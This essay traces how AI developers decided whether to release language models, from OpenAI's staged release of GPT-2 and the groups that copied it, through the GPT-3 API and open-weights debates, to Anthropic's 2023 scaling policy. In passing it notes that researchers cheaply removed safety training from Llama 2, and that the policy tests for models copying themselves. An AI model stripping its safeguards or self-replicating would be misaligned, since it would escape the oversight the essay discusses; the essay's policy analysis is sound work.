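GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. By predicting one word after another, it could continue any opening a user typed, and did so more coherently than earlier models. Given a two-sentence opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news report with an invented biologist from La Paz. Good results often took several attempts.

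OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company published a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the full model. First, people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles or fake social media posts. Second, although OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today", it expected that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and it wanted them to start discussing the question.

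Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff took both reasons seriously. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled people saying in 2018 that OpenAI should not release the model before the November midterms. Some weeks later, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the samples alarmed his colleagues. But he also described withholding the model as "a symbolic thing". He thought researchers should change their publication norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, so that they would be ready when it became important.

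Competition affected the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles as one of the exciting uses of a related model. Cameron expected Google to publish as usual, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

The first reason for the staged release held only if GPT-2 was dangerous and other groups would not soon publish an equivalent. The second could hold even if GPT-2 was harmless, provided that later models were dangerous. Another laboratory could therefore reject OpenAI's assessment of GPT-2 and still have a reason to follow its example.

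### The four releases

In February, OpenAI seemed to be withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 indefinitely, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It adopted the name "staged release" in May, when it updated the announcement.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
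| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first reported slightly lower counts for the smaller versions, so early accounts speak of 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Under this plan, OpenAI would consider how people used one version when deciding about the next. In August OpenAI said it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this.

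The plan had two weaknesses. A small model may be a poor guide to a larger one, since the fluency that worried OpenAI came largely from size. The plan also depended on research between releases, and OpenAI had few people to do it. Cameron said that in April a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from knowing enough to make good decisions.

OpenAI therefore gave some outside researchers access to the larger versions. By August it had named four partner groups. One studied how susceptible people are to digital disinformation, and another studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The others worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text. Their licence barred them from sharing the model or using it for anything else. All other researchers had to wait with the general public. Some found this offensive, particularly because OpenAI had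 let a few journalists try the model before the announcement.

### The companies that waited

Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open-source AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement. In May it said that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee gave Shevlane two reasons, neither of them related to misuse: publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much, and they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway.

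AI21, an Israeli company, went further and said that OpenAI had overemphasised the risk of fake news. It also doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". AI21 may have been showing professional courtesy, or it may have inferred that OpenAI knew something it did not. If it did infer this, it avoided the main harm of an informational cascade by publishing its own assessment, because others then had no reason to mistake its restraint for further evidence of danger.

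In August the chipmaker NVIDIA described Megatron, a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. NVIDIA published the training code but withheld the trained model, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. NVIDIA had a commercial reason for this choice, because the code helped people train large models on the chips it sells, and releasing a finished model would have done less for sales. One of the students who copied GPT-2 said that a high-school student could have done it with Megatron's code and enough money.

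The largest companies made similar decisions quietly.

- Facebook researchers, working with Harvard, trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detecting machine-written text in June 2019, and did not publish it. Facebook also withheld a poker-playing program that people could have used to cheat online.
- Google built a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020 and held it back, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias.
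- Microsoft announced a model of 17 billion parameters in February 2020 and kept it, according to Cameron, because of concerns about text generation. With an earlier chatbot, it had left out only a short piece of code needed to produce replies. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the chatbot's authors linked to them.

Google and Microsoft made their 2020 decisions after OpenAI had published the whole of GPT-2, so they were no longer waiting for its schedule. Their reasons also differed from OpenAI's. Google worried about what its own chatbot might say to people, while OpenAI had worried mainly about what people might do with GPT-2. Shevlane could not interview the researchers on these projects, so the evidence that they followed OpenAI comes largely from short public statements and from Cameron, who had an interest in believing it.

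Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to wait because they review papers before publication and can stop their employees from releasing a model, which a university department can rarely do. They also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff, who tend to worry about such releases. Cameron was in touch with the policy staff at other companies.

Meetings helped too. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the big AI companies, held a dinner on publication norms. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. But one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left wanting to look into adding such a check.

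### The groups that published

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI partly followed OpenAI's example. In late May, after about two months' work, it presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but built specifically to write fake news. The team had also trained detectors to recognise Grover's output. Participants in its tests found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

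The Grover team published its training code, its smaller models and all of its detectors. It held back the largest generator at first but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching their names on Google. He told Shevlane that he was not worried about the model because the detectors were a good defence for the time being. He said he had delayed its public release because some colleagues considered such models dangerous. He thought OpenAI was creating the greater danger by keeping GPT-2 from people who could look for defences. The team published the largest Grover model in September, when other large models were available.

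OpenAI's own restrictions helped lead to Grover. Zellers and his colleagues first applied for access to GPT-2, but at the time OpenAI offered them only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model. It did not let them change how the model chose its words, which their research required, so they built their own model.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. They emailed some of its authors for technical advice and got no reply. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its half-size version, they posted their own copy of the full-size model. It scored slightly worse than the original on most tests but better than anything OpenAI had released. They argued that if two students could copy the model, an attacker could too, so OpenAI was mainly holding back honest researchers.

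In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use to a propagandist. That criticism applied less to CTRL, because its users could specify a style, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories.

Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, originally criticised OpenAI, saying such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when he defended publishing CTRL, he said such models were dangerous and that this made openness more important. His colleagues added that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves. Shevlane finds this argument somewhat circular, since they used it to justify not restraining themselves.

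Before publishing, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, whose experts it described as drawing on "a broad set of values from across society". In practice, a few of the Partnership's employees gave Salesforce a list of questions, which it answered privately. The employees had to sign confidentiality agreements, and they did not consult the member organisations or recommend that Salesforce release the model. Salesforce refused to show Shevlane its answers. The company had adopted the idea that a laboratory should consider the risks before releasing a model, but outsiders could not tell whether considering them had affected its decision.

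### What a copy cost, and who paid

GPT-2's methods were not new, and anyone could collect similar text from the internet, so the main obstacle to copying it was the cost of computing. Shevlane estimates this cost at $25,000 to $50,000, while Salesforce researchers estimated $250,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth of computing, but they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

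Many companies and well-funded university groups could afford even the higher figures, so OpenAI needed all of them to cooperate. Google then enlarged the group by giving away computing time. The Brown students and Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, used Google's machines for free through a program for researchers, and the Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked Google for help with computing.

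Gokaslan said Google helped for commercial reasons. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to a particular type of chip. Google wanted them to use its chips instead of NVIDIA's, and for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's, which made the model good advertising. But according to Gokaslan, Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid news stories about the company handing out "lots of dangerous compute". One part of Google was therefore helping outsiders copy OpenAI's language model while some of the company's researchers withheld their own.

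### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Leahy had admired OpenAI, but he assumed that it was withholding GPT-2 out of greed. He called himself a "curious hacker" and distrusted authority. During a university vacation he set out to copy the full model, although he had never used the necessary software or chips before. It took him about 200 hours. The machines Google had lent him did not have enough memory, and he more or less gave up. When Google's staff asked what he thought of the service, he mentioned the problem, and they offered him a far more powerful system. He later valued the computing he had used at about $43,000.

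In early June 2019 he announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He explained his reasons at length and asked for counterarguments. The post spread beyond AI researchers to cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about motherhood. He thought most of those who replied wanted him to go ahead.

Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, using the example of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the OpenAI staff friendly and came to think the model was somewhat more dangerous than he had believed, but he still intended to publish it.

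Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies how to make very powerful AI safe. Leahy greatly admired its work. Shlegeris did not expect the release to do much direct harm. He was concerned about how laboratories would behave when they had far more powerful systems. He argued that they would rush if they faced ridicule or lost ground to rivals whenever they paused to check a system. In his view, OpenAI had taken a first step towards a norm that would let laboratories take their time, and Leahy was about to undermine it.

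This changed Leahy's mind. He thought there was a small chance that people would one day study GPT-2 as the origin of a norm, and he did not want to be remembered as the first to break it. He described the existing practice to Shevlane as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and felt that he had been part of the problem. Within a week of his first post, he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

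By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor, apparently weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. This had made him more inclined to release it, because it could do little harm, and he acknowledged that his decision to withhold it was mostly symbolic. The decision still shows how a norm can spread without its original rationale. OpenAI's staff had only partly convinced Leahy that the model was dangerous. Shlegeris largely conceded that it was not, and persuaded him with OpenAI's other reason.

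It is less clear that such persuasion could work on a larger scale. Leahy announced his plans in advance, asked people to argue with him, and had long conversations with people he respected. In 1939, no physicist of Fermi's standing made such an appeal to Joliot. OpenAI's policy team had no chance to persuade the Brown students, who did not tell it their plans. Salesforce did not contact the team either.

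### Did the delay achieve anything?

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The upper end matches Salesforce's release in September. The lower end may reflect how easily someone could have obtained the largest Grover model by email from late May.

The delay lasted longer than some critics expected. An assistant professor at New York University had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. But the delay was always likely to end early. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from the time, reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had copied the complete model, some of which were also staging their releases. If each of the five groups independently had an 80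 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that all of them would wait was about 33 per cent (0.8^5).

In the August report that the article summarises, OpenAI said it had found no malicious use of the versions it published. Its partners had found that readers could consider GPT-2's output as credible as *New York Times* articles, and that the output was very hard to detect. In November OpenAI again reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

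This finding could mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that OpenAI had withheld the dangerous version for long enough, so critics and supporters could both claim that it proved them right. It could also mean that misuse of the smaller versions went unnoticed, since anyone who downloads a model can run it in private.

The research done in the meantime had some value, because OpenAI's partners measured risks that it had only guessed at in February. But one of the most concrete defences, Grover's detectors, came from a team that objected to the policy and had built its own model because OpenAI would not give it adequate access. OpenAI would probably have learned more, and provoked fewer copies, if it had found a safe way to let many more researchers study the full model. It later let outsiders use GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service.

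By November the original reason for withholding GPT-2 had largely disappeared, because two comparable models had been available for weeks. Cameron admitted that these copies contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI said it had still kept to its plan after August to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last few weeks of the delay therefore served the second reason OpenAI had given in February and did little for the first. This was a mild form of drift within the original case, though OpenAI was open about it and had stated the second reason from the start.

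### Was it "responsible disclosure"?

In February OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from software security, where researchers delay publishing a flaw so that the program's maker can write a patch. OpenAI had no equivalent maker to wait for, because GPT-2 exploited people's usual assumption that a fluent article or product review has a human author, rather than a software flaw that someone could repair.

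Shevlane and Dafoe argue that such weaknesses are on average much harder to fix, because they are part of ordinary social life. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, since people who learn to distrust what they read may distrust true reports.

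Detectors come closest to a patch, but they have limits. When the Grover team used its detector to filter the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many new examples. An attacker with a copy could do the same filtering, which is a reason not to publish the detector. Websites would also have to pay to scan everything their users write, and would sometimes flag human writing as machine-generated. In the telephone case, somebody would have to monitor private calls.

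OpenAI's critics relied on the same comparison with software. Gokaslan noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, and thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long. But a month suits software only because it is often long enough to produce a patch. Without a patch to wait for, the comparison gives no reason to prefer a short delay or a long one.

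Shevlane and Dafoe use this argument mainly against prompt publication, but it is also a problem for staged release. If society cannot adapt to machine-written text within nine months, publishing the full model at the end of that period causes much the same harm, only later. The delay makes sense if its purpose is to find out whether the harm is serious, and if OpenAI might really stop if it was. "Staged release", the name OpenAI adopted in May, describes that purpose better.

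They stop short of saying that AI researchers should generally keep their work secret. Their comparison leaves out the other benefits of open science, and some misuses do have technical remedies. They also accept that a hostile government might build such a model unaided, but argue that a release decision should consider all the likely wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power than a state. The likely defenders included companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and could have worked out much of what they needed without OpenAI's help.

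### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised complaints from academics who study language processing. They said the model was nothing special, the press should not be covering it, and OpenAI was withholding it only to generate excitement. As Whittlestone and Ovadya record, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy.

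The critics had some evidence. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and in 2019 it was moving away from its non-profit structure and raising money. They were also right that GPT-2 used familiar methods. One researcher mocked the announcement, saying "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score in a standard word-prediction test by only 0.8.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI maintained the decision was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had expected a hostile reaction. OpenAI had to make the decision public if it wanted researchers to debate their norms. Quietly withholding the model, as Google and Microsoft later did with theirs, would have delayed misuse without starting any debate.

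Shevlane's more general explanation for the suspicion is that a laboratory that calls its model dangerous because it can do something new is also claiming credit for the advance. University researchers already felt that company laboratories received too much credit, so they heard the warning as a boast. Even an entirely sincere laboratory would have had this problem, so the charge is difficult to prove or refute from the announcement alone. OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. Cameron's wish to frame the subject before Google did could have served the public, the company or both.

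The publicity made established companies more cautious, because a release could now bring bad press, but it also made GPT-2 more attractive to copy. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth, and that copying something scary was "much cooler".

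## What became of staged release after 2019?

OpenAI described GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020. The next month, instead of releasing the model in stages, it began letting approved customers use it over the internet without giving them a copy. OpenAI had given away the full GPT-2 after withholding it for nine months, but it kept GPT-3. Other companies soon copied this arrangement, partly because it made money.

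### How the GPT-3 service began

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples, it could translate, answer trivia questions or correct grammar without further training. The researchers who built it wanted to avoid attention. Cameron told Shevlane that they held the paper back for some months and then published "a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis.

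The service began separately, as an internal tool that OpenAI's staff built in early 2020 for trying out the model, because they learned more about the model when more colleagues used it. They soon realised the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron recalled "a slight incentive to try and make some money". In July early customers began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, including writing working software, and the model became famous after all. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI took the chance to govern its model "almost by accident".

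When OpenAI (2020) announced the service, it gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could afford to run such large models, so a service would let smaller organisations benefit from them. And if people misused the model, OpenAI could restrict or withdraw their access, which it could not do once they had a copy.

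The second reason was sound. Leahy told Shevlane that running GPT-3 would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed that a service is in some ways more open than a download. The third reason was much more general than the case for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had named particular misuses in 2019 and then looked for them, but in 2020 it said a service "feels inherently safer" because it is hard to predict how people will use a model. This is true of almost any capable model, so other companies could give the same reason without examining their own models.

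### What the service could control

Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. The rules barred uses such as political applications and automatic posting on social media. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built software to look for forbidden uses. OpenAI also capped how much each customer could use the model, partly to stop anyone from training a copy on its output.

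Shevlane sees two main advantages in offering GPT-3 through an API over staged release. First, OpenAI could allow some uses of GPT-3 and forbid others, whereas the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, harmful or not. Second, OpenAI could change what it allowed after release. In April 2021, it found through monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players then complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

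Monitoring works less well when the text is harmless. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, got a doctoral student with access to run his prompts, and he posted the resulting self-help articles as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped on his own after two weeks, and OpenAI never intervened. OpenAI later reported that misuse of the service often differed from what it had feared most. This is a good reason to monitor how people use a model, but it also suggests that some of the fears of 2019 were misplaced.

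Academics could now study a large model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, a requirement that had been a major difficulty with GPT-2. But they could not inspect GPT-3's parameters or its training data, so they could not always tell whether it had solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data.

### Who copied the service?

The service could prevent misuse only while nobody published an equivalent model, and GPT-3's size made publishing one harder. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best". Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, was now trying to build an open version of GPT-3 with EleutherAI, a research collective. He thought researchers needed to understand such models before more dangerous ones arrived. This time Google's free computing was not enough. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, offered to supply the chips, but a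 global shortage delayed them. By February 2022 EleutherAI had published a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere trained similar models and sold access to them under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 had said in 2019 that OpenAI overemphasised the risk of fake news. Yet AI21's name linked to OpenAI's charter in many places in AI21's terms of use, so whoever drafted the terms had evidently consulted OpenAI's documents. Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, said OpenAI made its documentation public partly to shape how people thought about governing language models. OpenAI had also shown that customers would pay, which gave AI21 and Cohere a reason to imitate it whatever they thought of the risks.

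### Attempts to write rules for the whole field

Other people tried to draw general lessons from GPT-2. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI published the full model. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

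Of the researchers surveyed, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat. The survey used the term to mean a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is much less demanding than sending a manuscript to an outside body, as cryptographers did with the NSA. Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share their work. While 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. On average, they thought researchers should be encouraged to share models but not required to. By withholding its model, OpenAI had therefore broken a custom that other researchers valued but few considered an absolute duty.

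In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society. It also appointed ethics reviewers to look at papers that raised concerns. Zhang and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, and other AI conferences introduced similar measures. In principle, the conferences could have held back dangerous results, as American physics journals did in 1940. In practice, the measures mainly taught researchers to think about consequences. Shevlane found that the ethics reviewers usually just asked authors to revise what they had written about the impact of their work. AI researchers also often post a paper online when they submit it, so rejecting it may withhold very little.

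The Partnership on AI took a similar approach with a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing. For example, researchers imagine regretting the publication a year later and explain why. They also consider how their research will have changed society in 20 years. Such questions could prevent thoughtless copying, because researchers have to answer them about their own work. But nobody has to publish the answers, and Salesforce kept its own confidential.

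*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offered a six-level scale for describing release decisions. Solaiman had co-written OpenAI's announcement of the full GPT-2 and then moved to Hugging Face.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, read about the model | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2 in 2019 |
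| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based | Build products on the model, within set limits | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Examine the training data and every other component too | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 volunteer researchers |

The scale usefully corrected the habit of calling models simply open or closed. Staged release is an awkward fit, though, because it describes a sequence of releases, while the other levels describe what people can access at a given moment.

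Solaiman also plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers of language models more often closed or limited access after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly remained more open, while large companies tended to close their most powerful ones. Other developers may have been following OpenAI, but models also became more expensive to build and more valuable to sell over the same years, and either change could have produced the trend.

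### Competition becomes a stated reason

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the kinds of details that the company had published about its earlier models: the model's size and design, the hardware and computing used to train it, and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The report gives as reasons "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but it includes a long account of the model's risks.

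In February 2019, OpenAI published how it had built GPT-2 but withheld the full model. It later let paying customers use GPT-4 without disclosing how to build such a model.

OpenAI's two reasons for withholding details, safety and competition, support different policies. If safety were the only concern, OpenAI could publish any detail that would not help someone build a dangerous model. Concern about competitors would also lead it to withhold harmless details that rivals could use. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside experts, who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness. But it did not say which reason applied to which detail, so readers could not tell when a detail might become safe to publish.

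### What "staged release" came to mean

*Staged release*, an online post about what AI companies should do, notes that the term became vaguer once companies offered their best models only through services. It could mean offering a weaker version first, admitting a few users first, or switching on some features later. Each of these starts small, but the company never has to publish the model.

Staged release put pressure on OpenAI in 2019 because it had to keep deciding whether it had enough evidence to publish the next version. A company that gradually admits more customers to a service avoids that pressure, since it can call this staged release without ever having to justify withholding the model. The post also expresses doubt about staging when a new model is only slightly better than the last, but predicts that staging will matter more once small improvements could make catastrophic misuse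 possible.

OpenAI's account of the original case also became simpler. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full GPT-2. It did not mention that others had already published comparable models, which Cameron had acknowledged was part of the reason for the release. Anyone who knew only this version would miss how much the template had depended on what other groups did.

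### Open weights as a rival template

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In 2022, Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman had warned that approving users one by one is unreliable for a model they can download, because researchers share files with one another.

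Meta, by contrast, let almost anyone download Llama 2 in July 2023, including most businesses. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also noted that Meta did not depend on selling access to models. OpenAI did depend on it, so each company's view of safety suited its business.

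The Chinese company DeepSeek made open release harder to ignore as an alternative to staged release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in early 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a model comparable to one of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic soon moved ahead with new closed models, and an update from DeepSeek nearly caught up again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that he thought his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

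In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, this time releasing them all at once. Before the release, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity through further training, as a malicious user might. OpenAI judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. This testing was in line with its 2024 advice to the US government that tests of open models should cover the ways people could modify them.

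Such tests matter because people can easily remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Safety training only hides a model's abilities, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid this training in a large version of Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing.

### Are developers becoming more secretive?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies each year on how much they reveal about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. The companies revealed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and effects of their models.

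The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change. The 2025 index used new criteria, as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, points out, and it included some new companies, two of which scored near the bottom. The scores of individual companies are better evidence. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new criteria might explain the small losses, but they don't easily explain the large ones, because all six companies were scored on the same criteria. There were also clear reversals. For example, in 2024 AI21 disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

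A company that releases its model's weights may still disclose little else. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, below the average for all companies, including those with closed models. Anyone can run and modify a DeepSeek model, but without the training data and code, nobody can rebuild it from scratch or fully check how the company made it.

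Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reportedly began to delay papers as well. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) adds that strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, meant to keep competitors from benefiting. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the laboratory also held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

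These accounts all go back to one newspaper report that cites unnamed sources. If they are accurate, DeepMind's embargo resembled OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 only in that both postponed publication. Nothing suggests that DeepMind used the six months to study misuse or prepare defences. Withholding unflattering results also makes it harder for users to learn about a model's faults.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its secrecy. Fortune cites researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work, who think the rules may have weakened one of the main reasons to work there. A quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, but Zeki's figures can't separate the effect of the rules from that of pay or interest in rivals' work.

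### Do closed developers' reasons fit their models?

Closed developers withhold both the model and the details of how they made it, and their reasons for the two need separate checks.

The safety reason for withholding a model is strongest when the developer monitors its users and they have no equally good model to download instead. OpenAI told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running copies on their own computers. But hackers who lose access may switch to a downloadable model, and the benefit of withholding shrinks as downloadable models improve.

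GPT-3 is a good test of how much safety mattered in OpenAI's decisions to withhold models. OpenAI published the original GPT-2 when comparable copies appeared. By the middle of 2022, researchers could download Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, which were about the size of GPT-3, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3, which still earned money. Monitoring customers may still have been worthwhile, since many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or hardware to run their own. Even so, withholding had drifted from temporary to permanent, though OpenAI had openly listed revenue as a reason from the beginning.

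Competition explains the secrecy about technical details better than safety does, because even a few months' lead is commercially valuable. The safety argument depends on the details helping someone build a dangerous model much sooner. DeepSeek came close to the best closed models within months, so withholding the details probably delays competitors only briefly, although publishing them might still save less capable groups a lot of work.

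### Do open developers' reasons fit theirs?

The usual arguments for open weights are also general. Open weights let researchers study the model and small companies adapt it, and they keep a few firms from controlling the technology. OpenAI adds that companies publish weights to build their brand, recruit staff and attract outside developers. These arguments apply equally to the weak models of 2020 and the strong ones of 2026, so they cannot show that a particular model is safe to publish.

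A developer can fill this gap by measuring what its model adds to the risk. OpenAI did so before it published gpt-oss, so its reasons for openness fit that model. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more capable. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but the evidence needs to be reassessed for each stronger generation. Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Meta may have assessed them privately, since the framework did not commit it to publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell whether its reasons for openness still held. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful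 about what it open-sourced.

Özcan and colleagues also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and careful testing by OpenAI or Meta does not prevent it.

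## Do written safety frameworks keep the reasons for withholding?

After GPT-2, most of the reasons AI developers gave for withholding or releasing a model were too general to test against that model. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out in advance the conditions under which it would withhold a model, in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who had explained the possible misuses of GPT-2 to Connor Leahy in 2019. The policy became a template for other companies and then for governments.

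### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's (2023) policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

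Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training, after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If a model tested just below the warning level, its effective compute could then increase almost fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

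If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless it had level 3 security in place, strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. It would release a level 3 model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from it and failed. The policy also allowed restricted release to a few vetted users, such as cancer researchers who needed a model's hazardous knowledge of biology.

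Anthropic also wrote that it could move a model to a lower, less restrictive level if defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere. But it excluded other companies' language models when judging availability, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

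### Why a written condition should prevent drift

The companies that waited for OpenAI in 2019 copied a delay, and most of them did not check whether OpenAI's reason applied to their own models. A rule of the form "if the model can do this, then we need these safeguards" spreads as easily as a blanket policy, but a company that copies it still has to test and judge each of its own models. The rule also makes clear what would end the restriction, which OpenAI's February 2019 announcement did not do.

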